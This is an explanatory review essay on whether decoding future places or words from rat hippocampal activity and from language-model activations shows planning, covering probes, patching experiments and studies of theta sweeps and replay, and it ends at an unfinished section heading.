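# Decoding the Future and Using It: Evidence for Planning in Brains and Neural Networks

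## Why does decoding a future not show that a system plans?

Neural decoding means estimating a variable, such as an animal's location or the next word of a text, from recorded activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists apply it to the hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in one particular location. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks arrive at their outputs, apply decoding to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers in both fields sometimes decode a future variable, such as a place the animal has not reached or a word the model has not written. Many take such a result as evidence that the animal or the model is planning.

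A rat pauses at a junction in a maze. While it stands still, place cells that represent the left arm fire briefly, and a moment later the rat goes left. Such activity occurs in fast sequences called theta sequences and replay. An observer may well conclude that the rat pictured the left arm, expected food there and chose it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar case in language models. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write the second, which might be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, but Ma and Rui could predict it from the models' internal activity at the break far better than they could predict a word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. The natural conclusion is that the model picked "night" first and then wrote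 a line that would end with it.

Either conclusion may be true, but the decoding doesn't establish either one, because systems that don't plan can also contain decodable information about what they will do next.

### How researchers decode a place or a word

To decode a place, an experimenter first records the place cells while the rat explores and works out each cell's average firing rate at every location. The experimenter then takes a short window of time, counts the spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons emit) and asks which location would best account for those counts. Bayes' rule supplies the answer:

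P(x | k) ∝ P(x) · ∏ᵢ [ fᵢ(x)^kᵢ · e^(−τ·fᵢ(x)) ]

Here x is a location, kᵢ is the number of spikes from cell i, fᵢ(x) is that cell's average rate at x, and τ is the length of the window. P(x) is the probability of the location before the spikes are taken into account. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events with a known average rate. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* uses this decoder with 80-millisecond windows and the same P(x) for every location.

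For example, suppose the maze has only a left arm and a right arm. Cell A fires 20 times a second in the left arm and 5 times a second in the right, and cell B does the reverse. In one 80-millisecond window, cell A fires twice and cell B stays silent. The left arm scores 20² × e⁻² and the right arm scores 5² × e⁻². The exponential terms cancel, so the ratio is 400 to 25, or 16 to 1, and the decoder gives the left arm a probability of 16/17, about 94%. If the rat is standing at the junction at that moment, the decoded location differs from its actual location.

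The decoder's probabilities always sum to one over the locations in the maze, so it assigns all its probability to those locations even if the spikes have nothing to do with place. Experimenters can check a decoder against the rat's true position, as in *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, but they have no such check for a place that the rat is only thought to be considering.

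In artificial networks the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). A linear probe, in the description of Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, computes one score for each possible answer c:

l_c = w_c · g

The list g holds the activations, and the list w_c holds the weights the probe has learned for answer c. In another invented example, g is (2, −1), the weights for "night" are (1.5, 0.5) and the weights for "day" are (0.5, 1). "Night" then scores 2.5 and "day" scores 0, and the usual conversion into probabilities gives "night" about 92%. Ma and Rui trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. The labels came from the words the models went on to write. A probe trained this way learns any pattern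 that accompanies the later word, whether or not the pattern helps to produce that word.

### What planning requires

Bush and colleagues studied an artificial agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition does not require a separate, explicit model of the world, so it can apply to a rat or a language model as well as to a chess program.

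*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) defines planning differently. It takes what it calls a behaviourist approach and measures planning by what an agent can do. In one of its tests, a Sokoban agent solves considerably more puzzles when it gets extra thinking time before the first move. This tells us about the agent's abilities, but Bush and colleagues point out that some mechanism other than planning might produce the same behavior, so they look inside the agent.

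A decoded future is mainly evidence about the first part of the definition. When the rat's place cells represent the left arm, the rat might be comparing that arm with other options. But the decoder's output doesn't show whether it is doing so, whether it predicts what it would find in the left arm, or whether the activity affects its turn.

### A rat that alternates by habit

In an imaginary maze, the food switches sides on every trial, and a rat has learned a fixed routine of turning the opposite way from last time. The rat needs to remember only its previous turn.

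An experimenter records the rat's brain activity just before each of 100 turns and trains a decoder to predict the coming turn. Because the rat always alternates between left and right, activity that encodes its memory of the last turn is enough to predict the next one. With clean recordings, the decoder predicts all 100 turns correctly, even though the rat has not formed any courses of action or predicted anything about either arm.

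A second rat in the same maze could consider both arms at each junction, recall that the food switches sides, predict where the food will be and go there. It would make the same turns as the first rat, and the decoder would do equally well.

How much should successful decoding shift anyone's opinion about which rat they have? The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under each hypothesis. The numbers here are invented and allow for some noise in the recordings:

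- P(decodable | planner) = 0.95
- P(decodable | habit) = 0.93
- Likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.93 ≈ 1.02

An observer who began with even odds would move from a 50% to a 50.5% belief that the rat plans. Recording more trials would make the observer more certain that the turn is decodable, but would barely change the ratio. A useful test needs an outcome that the two hypotheses predict differently. For instance, the experimenter could let the rat eat its fill of the food in one arm and see whether it avoids that arm on the next trial. If a rat that plans did so with probability 0.8 and a rat acting from habit with probability 0.1 (again, invented figures), the ratio would be 8, and seeing the rat avoid the arm would raise the observer's belief from 50% to 89%.

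The habitual rat also shows that using a state differs from planning with it. A system makes causal use of a state if changing only that state changes later processing or behavior in the way the state's content predicts. If the experimenter switched the rat's memory from "left last time" to "right last time", the rat would turn the other way, so it makes causal use of the decoded activity. But that activity could equally well be described as a memory of the last turn or an intention about the next one, because in this maze the rat's last turn always predicts its next.

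### Other reasons why a future may be readable

Besides memory of the past, a common cause can also make a future decodable without planning. A light above the left arm might excite the place cells for that arm and, through a separate pathway, start the rat moving left. The activity would then predict the turn without contributing to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give a comparable example for language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, but a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, since the current number and a simple rule determine all the later ones.

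The rat may also have formed its intention long before it reached the junction. In that case the decoded activity does concern the future, and it may well control the turn, but the recording at the junction does not show how the intention arose. The rat might have compared the arms while still in the start box, or it might have followed a routine from the beginning.

Decoded information may also be left over, meaning that the system retains it but no longer uses it. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for their own probe results. The network's activity at the line break draws on the word "fright", so it could contain the sound of that word even if no later computation uses it from that position. To test this, they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. The replacement substantially changed the rhyme in only one of the models they tested,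 Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the others, although probes had also found rhyme information at the line break in the largest of these. The others relied on the original rhyme word throughout the second line.

Finally, a sufficiently powerful decoder that receives a full description of a puzzle could calculate a good move on its own, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by training the same kind of probe on the raw puzzle board, where it performed far worse than on the agent's activations. The smallest probes also had only 160 adjustable weights, which leaves little capacity for solving Sokoban. Such controls test only the decoder, so they do not rule out a common cause, a memory or leftover information.

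### Information that is carried, usable and used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists on what people mean when they call something a representation, provides a vocabulary for these differences. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, that is, anything it statistically depends on. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

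A stronger sense requires that the information be useful for the system's goals, that it be in a format later stages could use, or both. Information can have one of these properties without the other. The texture of the maze walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but irrelevant to a rat looking for food. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for many purposes, but the brain has to process them much further before that information is easy to extract.

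The strongest sense requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state has a causal effect on later processing or behavior. Baker and colleagues place linear decoding one step below this. It can show that relevant information is present in a convenient format that the system could use, but the state may still have no causal effect. They do not rank the three senses by merit. An engineer who wants to drive a prosthetic arm from brain signals mostly needs usable information, whatever the brain does with it. But in an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers reported that they think of representations as used while publishing work that establishes only that they are usable, and none reported the reverse.

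A probe can predict a language model's later output from activity that has little effect on that output. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked language models for stories with an animal character and trained probes to predict the animal from the models' activity at the end of the prompt, before the story began. They did the same for response length, the number of reasoning steps and several other attributes. They counted a model as showing "response planning" if a probe predicted such an attribute better than a trivial baseline. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and obtained similar probe scores for Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study. They then copied the activity at the last token of one prompt into the same position of another prompt, at every layer. If that activity determined the animal, the second story should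 have taken on the first story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and most of the time the animal did not change.

The result is strong but not conclusive. The copying affected only one position, so a model could still use the rest of its original prompt, and the intervention worked somewhat better in Llama-3 8B than in the other models. Even so, the result weakens the inference from a good probe to a plan. Hanna and Ameisen add that the stories gave little sign of preparation. For example, one introduced a "small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

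Even proof that a system uses the decoded activity could leave open what that activity represents. Baker and colleagues cite the frog, which has a brain region that responds to small, dark, moving spots and mediates the capture of prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still disagree about whether the activity represents food or merely small moving objects. The same difficulty arises with the alternating rat, whose brain activity could represent its last turn or its next one.

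### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced this problem well before anyone probed a language model for rhymes. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is the paper's name for the principle that if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the patterns represent it.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that a linear classifier can extract information from combinations of signals that the brain doesn't use. The dictum is plausible because a neuron, like a linear classifier, roughly adds up many signals with different weights, so it seems that the next neuron along could extract whatever the classifier can. But linear classifiers are "informationally greedy". They use any weighted combination that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain relies on it.

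Their best evidence comes from visual motion. Area MT specializes in processing motion, and Baker and colleagues note that stimulating it changes a monkey's judgments about which way things are moving. Yet in one brain-imaging study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from MT. Ranking the two regions by decoding accuracy would get their roles wrong. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, single-neuron recordings show that certain regions strongly represent the identity of faces, but a classifier could not recover it from brain images of the same regions.

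Decoded futures are appealing mainly because they predict what the animal or the model will do. Ritchie and colleagues accept that a link to behavior helps, but they do not think it is enough to show that the system uses the decoded information. A region may contain information that reliably correlates with the information used elsewhere, so its activity can predict behavior without guiding it. They would prefer researchers to start from a psychological model of how an observer uses the activity, and to test its detailed predictions. For example, people should categorize an object faster when the activity pattern it evokes lies further from the boundary between two categories, and experiments have found that they do.

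Much of this critique concerns brain imaging, which averages over large numbers of neurons. Recordings of individual place cells avoid some of the problems this averaging causes. The argument about greedy classifiers still applies to these recordings, and it also applies to language models, where a probe can draw on thousands of activations. The proposed remedy, a model that predicts reaction times, is a stricter test than a classifier alone, but it is still correlational. Only an intervention directly tests whether the system uses the decoded information.

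### Defining planning by decodability

Some researchers address the gap between decoding and planning by defining planning in terms of what can be decoded. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) propose that planning at a given scale exists if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model generates it. They set aside whether models plan in a human sense and take no position on the mechanism. They also acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that are not there, and that a failure to decode plans would not prove that there are none.

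Their experiments mostly concern Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, at the break between two paragraphs. One method copies the model's activity at the break into a fresh run with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model continue from there. Another uses a linear map to convert the activity into a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, which a separate system then turns into text. The researchers scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph that the model had actually written, using a measure on which closer texts score higher:

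| Source of the predicted paragraph | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt, no activity copied | 0.20 |
| Activity copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activity | 0.55 |
| Model rerun on all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The activity at the break was thus about as informative as seeing the next five tokens. It conveyed subject matter better than detail. With the linear map, 76% of the predicted paragraphs were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the blank prompt, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the real paragraph. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole document gave even weaker results. Pochinkov and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how far the decoded signals cause what the model writes.

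This approach turns a vague dispute into a measurement that researchers can repeat on other models and at other scales, from a paragraph to a document. It also suits monitoring, because an accurate forecast of what a model is about to write is equally useful whether it rests on a plan, a habit or a leftover trace. The copying method shows slightly more than ordinary probing does, because the model itself turns the activity into text. This shows that the model can use the information when nothing else is available, but not that it relies on the information when it has the full text.

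Under this definition, the measurement no longer separates planning from other explanations. The model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would qualify as planning, and so would the rat that always turns the other way. The last row of the table shows the same problem. A rerun on the preceding text comes close to the real paragraph, so activity that only summarized that text would also predict a good deal of what follows. The prompts also gave a vague list of topics to cover, so some of what the decoders recovered may be memory of the request.

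## What futures can be decoded from the rat hippocampus, and do they predict choices?

Experimenters have decoded places other than the rat's current position from two kinds of fast place-cell activity. Theta sequences, also called theta sweeps, occur while the rat moves, and replay occurs mostly while it pauses or sleeps. Both can trace a route that the rat is about to take, and researchers have proposed both as mechanisms of planning. A first test of these proposals is whether the decoded route helps predict the rat's next move better than its past and present movement alone.

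Let C be the next choice, D the decoded place or path, H the rat's history of choices and rewards, and M its present position, heading and speed. The decoded content passes the test if

P(C | D, H, M) ≠ P(C | H, M)

The formula includes history (H) because the next turn of a rat that alternates by habit can be predicted from its last. It includes movement (M) because a rat that has started to lean left will probably go left, and its place cell activity may simply reflect that movement. Experiments differ considerably in how well they control for H and M.

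### Recording sequences that last a tenth of a second

Experimenters record place cells by lowering tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires, into the hippocampus, often into a subregion called CA1. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) used 40 tetrodes in each rat and recorded up to 250 cells at once. The same wires pick up slower voltage changes that many neurons produce together. While a rat moves, these voltages rise and fall 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm.

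Within each theta cycle, cells that represent places at or behind the rat usually fire before cells that represent places ahead of it. Decoding the whole cycle at once would blur these places together. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore decoded windows of a sixth of a cycle, or 14 to 28 milliseconds, and moved the window forward by a quarter of its width each time. The decoded locations form a short path that usually starts near the rat and runs ahead of it. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) measured paths that advanced about 4 to 15 times faster than the rat was running.

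Finding replay requires a different method, because the theta rhythm is weak when the rat stands still. Pfeiffer and Foster looked for moments when the rat was almost motionless and the combined firing of all the recorded cells rose far above its average. Most of these bursts coincided with sharp-wave ripples, which are brief, very fast oscillations in the hippocampus. They decoded each burst in 20-millisecond windows and kept it only if the decoded position moved in small steps and ended at least 40 centimetres from where it began. They then scrambled the cells' identities or place fields 5,000 times, and the scrambled data almost never met the same criteria. They found 2,028 replay events in four rats, lasting about 104 milliseconds on average and covering up to two metres.

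The scrambling shows that the cells fired in the order of a path through the arena, but not why they did. The criteria also discarded more than half of the bursts in every session, so conclusions about replay apply only to the minority that traced a clean path.

### Replay toward a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster tested rats in a square arena two metres wide, with 36 identical wells in the floor. Each rat first searched for chocolate milk in a well that changed every time, then returned to a "Home" well, which changed only from day to day. In the first 19 trials of a day, no two searches ended at the same well, so a rat that had just found the milk had not yet made the trip Home from there that day, though it knew where to go.

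When the rats paused away from Home, replay represented the Home well more than any other well and most often ended there. It did not similarly overrepresent wells where the rats had spent more time. To compare replay with behavior, the experimenters drew circles of increasing size around the rat and measured the angle between the replayed path and the rat's real path where each crossed the circle. Replay away from Home was closer to the path the rat took next than to the path it had arrived by, including on the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face Home or their coming path during these events, and replay matched the coming path better than the direction they were facing.

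These comparisons rule out the possibility that replay simply repeated the last trip or reflected the rat's heading. They are less able to rule out an effect of past reward, because Home was both the next destination and the one place that had reliably provided milk. The best evidence against that explanation comes from times when the rat did not go Home next. Replay still matched the path the rat then took, and it represented Home less than it did before trips Home.

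Replay can even include places where the rat has never walked. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* describes rats that saw food delivered to an unvisited part of a maze. When the rats later rested, their place cells fired in sequences corresponding to that part, but not to a similar part without food. Past movement cannot explain this, although the sight of the food might. The paper's reviewers recommended more cautious language about "desired paths" because forward and reverse sequences were equally common, and a representation of the coming route should mostly run forward.

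### Separating the last reward from the next choice

In 2021 the neuroscientists Anna Gillespie and Loren Frank published an experiment that separated past reward from future choice. The Simons Foundation's article *Hippocampal Replay* describes a maze with eight arms, one of which provided a reward. A rat had to find this arm and keep returning to it. After a series of rewards, the experimenters moved the reward to another arm and the rat had to search again. During the search, the rat was often about to enter a different arm from the one where it had recently been rewarded, so the experimenters could tell which of the two a replay event represented.

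Frank had expected replay to sample future options, but it was only unreliably related to the rat's coming movement. The most common replay event traced the route to the previously rewarded arm. This continued for 10 to 20 trials, including trials on which the rat had already learned the new location and was going there. This replay fails by the standard of prediction because it followed H and added little about C.

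Gillespie and Frank conclude that replay mainly refreshes memories of places that have been valuable, so that new experience does not overwrite them. On this view, the bias toward Home in the earlier experiment would reflect past rewards there. The view does not easily explain the trips elsewhere. Frank suggests that replay before those trips may have reactivated some older goal, but says he has not demonstrated this. Brad Pfeiffer accepts that he cannot tell from his data whether replay guided the rats or simply traced the quickest path, which the rats then also took. He thinks replay might serve both memory and planning, depending on the task.

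The eight-arm maze is the better test of whether replay represents the immediate next choice, because it was designed to separate two explanations that are mostly confounded in the open arena. It does not show that replay is useless for later decisions, since replay could maintain a memory of good places that the rat uses when it plans, even if replay does not represent the plan itself.

Yu and colleagues found replay toward the goal in a third setting, a maze that never offered the rats a direct route. The 537 replay events were therefore not copies of routes the rats had walked. But the goal stayed in one place throughout each session, so the past and next rewards were in the same direction.

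### Sweeps toward both arms

Research on theta sweeps and decisions began with a 2007 report by Adam Johnson and David Redish. They recorded from CA3, another subregion of the hippocampus, while rats made decisions in a maze. When a rat reached a choice point, the decoded location swept forward down one path and then down the other. The sweeps ran mostly ahead of the rat, which suggested that they represented possible futures more than recent travels. The study did not settle whether the content of the sweeps predicted the rat's choice. Pfeiffer and Foster later attributed the difficulty of showing such a link to the need to record many cells in a rat that had thoroughly covered its environment.

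Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, had far more data, with 1,756 cells from 12 rats. The rats ran up a central stem, then chose the left or right arm, and were rewarded for alternating between them. As they approached the fork, cells for the left arm could fire on one theta cycle and cells for the right arm on the next, switching about eight times a second. The researchers found 141 stretches in which the decoded arm switched on at least four successive cycles, and 93 of these were each unlikely to have occurred by chance. The switching occurred at running speed, without the side-to-side head movements that earlier researchers had associated with deliberation.

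The decoded arm did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. This result barely helps to tell whether the rat was planning, because it would be expected either way. A rat comparing the two arms would have to represent both, and activity that switched between the arms for a reason unrelated to the decision would also fail to predict the choice.

Kay and colleagues scored each cell's alternation from −1, if it fired on adjacent cycles, to 1, if it fired only on every other cycle. In CA3, the median score was 0.05 when rats approached the fork and −0.16 when they ran back down the stem. Scores in the other two subregions were also higher on the approach. The researchers took this to mean that an imminent choice engages the alternation. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, later interpreted such activity more broadly, as representing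 possibilities in general and not specifically projecting experience into the future.

Tang and colleagues looked for the choice in a second brain region at the same time. They recorded nine rats learning a similar alternation task, with electrodes in the hippocampus and in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. By the eighth session, the rats chose the correct outer arm about 81% of the time. The researchers decoded the activity at two speeds, once within individual theta sequences and once in slower windows of 120 milliseconds, which average over roughly a whole cycle. Before the rats reached the fork, the results were as follows:

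| Activity before the fork | Hippocampus | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Slower activity (120-millisecond windows) | Predicts the choice | Predicts the choice |
| Theta sequences | Represent both arms about equally | Predict the choice |

So the hippocampus contained information about the coming choice, but not in its theta sequences. The slower signal depends on splitter cells. These cells fire differently at the same location depending on the animal's recent choices or its upcoming goal (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026, *The hippocampus as a generative model*).

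In an alternation task, as with the habitual rat, a decoder trained on correct trials could succeed by reading out the memory of the last turn. Errors help to separate that memory from the coming choice. On an error, the rat returns to the arm it has just left, so a pure memory signal would make the decoder predict the other arm. Tang and colleagues found that the slower activity identified the chosen arm about as well on errors as on correct trials, which suggests that it follows the coming choice and not only the last one. It is harder to rule out that the activity reflects the rat's present movement. The rats ran at similar speeds on correct and incorrect trials, but speed would not show whether they were already drifting toward one side of the stem.

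Replay at the central well, before the run began, did differ between correct trials and errors. A classifier using the joint reactivation of hippocampal and prefrontal cells predicted better than chance whether the coming trial would be correct. Tang and colleagues infer that rats may choose a destination before they set off, and that activity on the stem then maintains the choice. If so, the hippocampal sweeps toward both arms come after the decision and would not produce it, though they might still let a rat change its mind.

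### Alternation where there is nothing to decide

In 2025 Vollan, Gardner, Moser and Moser reported that sweeps alternate between left and right even when a rat has no maze arms to choose between. They recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, while rats explored an open space. The location represented in this region swept forward and to the left on one theta cycle, then forward and to the right on the next. The alternation also appeared during REM sleep. Hippocampal sweeps pointed in broadly the same directions but came slightly later, as expected if the hippocampus received them from the entorhinal cortex.

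Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, asked whether this could explain the apparent deliberation at a fork. They simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. During the first half of each theta cycle, the simulated entorhinal signal stayed at the rat's position. During the second half, it shot ahead in a straight line, 20 degrees to the left or right of the rat's heading, and changed sides every cycle. It ignored the walls. Each place cell fired according to its distance d from the signal:

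r = r_max · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here r_max, the highest firing rate, was 20 spikes a second, and σ, the width of the place field, was 15 centimetres.

With their settings, a sweep lasts 50 milliseconds and covers 40 centimetres. If the simulated rat is 30 centimetres short of the fork and the sweep goes left, the sweep ends about 8 centimetres beyond the fork and 14 centimetres to the left, at a point that may lie outside the maze. A cell for the nearest spot in the left arm then fires at about 18 spikes a second, and the cell for the matching spot in the right arm fires at about 3. The decoder can choose only among places that the rat has visited, so it assigns the sweep to the left arm. It assigns the next cycle's sweep to the right arm. The decoded path therefore appears to run up the stem and around the corner into each arm in turn, although the simulation contains no options, goal or evaluation.

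A simulation can only show that this could happen. Nakano and colleagues therefore analyzed public recordings from Vollan's group, which covered 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells in and next to the medial entorhinal cortex of one rat. The rat performed an alternation task in an M-shaped maze, where each outer arm has another corner before the reward. As the rat approached the fork, hippocampal sweeps alternated between the two arms, and entorhinal cells tuned to the matching direction fired roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds earlier.

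The more informative comparisons came from places where the rat had less to decide. On the way back from an outer arm, the rule always required a turn into the central arm, but hippocampal activity still alternated between the central arm and the arm on the far side. At the outer corners, the track continued in only one direction, but cells for the continuing arm and cells for the corner itself still fired on alternate cycles. If alternation were a sign of weighing options, it should have weakened or disappeared at a forced turn.

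The forced turns still left the rat some options, since it briefly stepped into the dead end of one corner on 4 of 20 runs before continuing. The hippocampal result was also not statistically significant in one of the corner conditions, and all of this evidence comes from a single animal. The model assumes that entorhinal sweeps drive hippocampal ones, which the time lag supports but cannot prove. *Skipping ahead*, a review by Robinson and Brandon (2021), proposed a wider circuit for separating possible futures across theta cycles, including the medial septum and the nucleus reuniens.

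Even so, the forced-turn control changes the interpretation of the earlier alternation. It may also explain the timing that Kay and colleagues observed. When a rat approaches a fork, leftward and rightward sweeps enter different arms and activate different cells, but when it runs back down a single stem, both kinds of sweep cover the same stretch of track. Alternation would then be easier to detect before a choice, even if the underlying rhythm were the same everywhere.

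### Sweeps that point to the goal

Yu and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about planning, using a maze that separates the direction a rat moves from the direction of its goal. The Honeycomb maze has 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower. The rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds, often turning around, until two neighboring platforms rise. It steps onto one of them, and the process repeats until it reaches an unmarked goal. Because the available steps are largely random, the rat often moves or faces away from the goal.

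The researchers decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats. To measure how consistently the sweeps pointed in one direction, they used the mean resultant length,

R = (1/N) · √[ (Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)² ]

where θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and a reference direction, such as the direction of the goal, and N is the number of sweeps. R is 1 if all the angles are the same and 0 if they are evenly spread around the circle. Three sweeps that point 30 degrees left of the goal, straight at it and 30 degrees right of it give an R of 0.91.

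Sweep directions clustered most tightly around the direction of the goal, less tightly around the direction of movement, and only weakly around the direction of the head. The clustering around the goal remained after the researchers statistically removed the effect of movement. When a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps typically ran backward, past the rat and toward the goal. Yu and colleagues also reanalyzed 85,210 sweeps from the Home-well arena and found that the bias toward Home was about twice as strong when the rats were heading there as when they were searching for a random well.

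In four of the rats, the researchers moved the goal and recorded again after training them on the new one, which took six days in one case. The sweeps then pointed more toward the new goal than the old one. In the eight-arm experiment, replay kept returning to the old goal, but the two experiments measured activity at different stages of learning. Because the Honeycomb maze recordings were made after training, they cannot show whether sweeps lagged behind behavior while the rats were still learning.

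The evidence linking sweeps to choices comes from the last five seconds of each wait. The researchers compared 24,200 sweeps that preceded a correct choice, meaning a step to the platform nearer the goal, with 7,938 that preceded an incorrect one. The rats made more errors far from the goal, and distance also affected the sweeps, so the researchers corrected for distance. After this correction, sweeps were more concentrated around the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones. The difference held in a separate analysis that matched the trials by distance. Both tests compared only five animals, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in one test and 1% in the other. The result is credible, but the effect is modest despite the large number of sweeps.

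Yu and colleagues conclude that theta sweeps are "neural substrates for online goal-directed planning". Their evidence that sweeps predict choices is mixed. The sweeps predicted whether the rat's step would be a good one, but their direction had no significant correlation with the direction in which the rat later moved or faced. The researchers consider this lack of correlation a strength, since it means that the sweeps are not just prepared movements.

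### Do the two results conflict?

The measurements are compatible. The entorhinal rhythm described by Vollan's group does not explain the Honeycomb data by itself, because a fixed alternation to the left and right of a rat's heading cannot produce sweeps that run backward to a goal behind it. Sweeps toward a goal on open platforms also do not show that the alternation at a fork is deliberation. Yu and colleagues built a model that produces both alternating and goal-directed sweeps. In it, a ring of simulated cells represents direction and passes its activity on to place cells. Cells that have just fired become less responsive for a moment, which pushes the next sweep to the other side. The sweeps turned toward the goal when the researchers added an input signaling its direction, and went back to alternating around the direction of movement when they removed that input.

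Researchers disagree about how far either pattern generalizes. Nakano and colleagues point out that the goal-directed account is hard to extend to the M-shaped maze. The outer arms fold back toward the start, so a rat running up the central stem has the reward behind it. Sweeps that pointed straight at the goal would run backward there and help little in choosing an arm, but the recorded sweeps ran forward. A rat might instead treat the fork or the next corner as a temporary goal, but the theory would then need a rule for when this happens. They also acknowledge contrary evidence. A later study by Vollan's group found that entorhinal sweeps can follow the direction of food or of movement, and other researchers have reported hippocampal sweeps to remote places that changed with the task's rules and rewards.

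Nakano and colleagues propose an "F-maze" to test whether a fixed left–right rhythm explains why sweeps alternate between the arms of a maze. It offers the same choice as a T-maze, but both arms branch off to the right. If sweeps still alternate between the arms, a left–right rhythm cannot be the reason, and their content must depend on the task. If the alternation disappears but the rats perform as well as in a T-maze, they would not seem to need it. Worse performance might mean that they had been relying on it, although two arms on the same side could also be harder to tell apart.

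Even if the left–right rhythm is automatic and originates in the entorhinal cortex, another region could still use it to look up the value of one arm and then the other. The forced-turn result means that alternation is not evidence of deliberation, but it does not show that rats never use alternation to deliberate.

### What a link with correct choices can establish

The difference between correct and incorrect choices in the Honeycomb maze is the closest these sweep experiments come to connecting hippocampal content with good decisions. This result has a clear advantage over the alternation results because the sweeps occurred before the rats knew which two platforms would rise, so they cannot have been preparation for stepping onto one of them. For the same reason, the rats cannot have been using the sweeps to compare the two platforms. At most, the sweeps kept the direction of the goal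 available for the comparison that came next.

A common cause could produce the same association between sweeps and choices. In the model by Yu and colleagues, the direction of the goal comes from outside the hippocampus, possibly from the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important locations, or from the prefrontal cortex. That signal might guide the choice directly while also turning the sweeps toward the goal. In an invented example, the rat chooses correctly 85% of the time when the signal is clear and the sweeps point to the goal, but only 55% of the time when the signal is faint and the sweeps scatter. Choices would then be correct 30 percentage points more often after well-aimed sweeps, even if the rat would make the same choices without them.

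Attention or motivation could play the same role. The researchers found no significant differences in behavior between waits before correct and incorrect choices, apart from distance to the goal. This makes large differences in activity unlikely, but a rat could behave the same way while having temporarily lost track of where it is. The sweeps also became better aligned with the goal over a session without a significant improvement in the rats' choices, which fits poorly with a simple causal account. This mismatch is not decisive, because the rats had trained extensively beforehand and may have had little room to improve.

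Sweeps were better aimed before good choices than before bad ones. If they had been equally well aimed, it would have been hard to argue that they help rats choose. That could easily have happened, as it did for the direction in which the same sweeps started out from the rat, which was no better aligned with the goal before correct choices. To find out whether a sweep's aim affects the choice, an experimenter has to change the sweep. Yu and colleagues suggest intervening at the phases of the theta cycle when the activity represents places ahead of the rat rather than its current position.

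## What happens to choices when hippocampal activity is disrupted?

Well-aimed sweeps tend to come before good choices, but a rat might choose just as well without them. To find out whether choices depend on sweeps, researchers have studied what rats and people do when the hippocampus is damaged, silenced or disturbed. The coarsest methods remove tissue or silence a whole region for hours. Finer methods cut single ripples short, or disturb the order in which place cells fire without changing where each cell fires.

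If a rat takes more wrong turns after such an intervention, there are at least three possible reasons:

- Learning: the rat needs the activity to learn how the task works, for example that the reward alternates between two arms.
- Memory: the rat knows the rule, but needs the activity to store or recall a particular fact, such as which arm it visited last.
- The present decision: the rat knows the rule and remembers the facts, but needs the activity while it is choosing, to work out which way to go.

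Disrupting hippocampal activity could cause errors by impairing a rat's learning, its memory or its present decision. Only an effect on the decision would show that the activity at a junction helps the rat plan its turn there. Experimenters can rule out a failure to learn the rule by waiting until the rats have mastered the task before intervening. Memory and decision are harder to separate, because a rat usually has to recall something to decide.

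### Silencing the hippocampus in a test of planning

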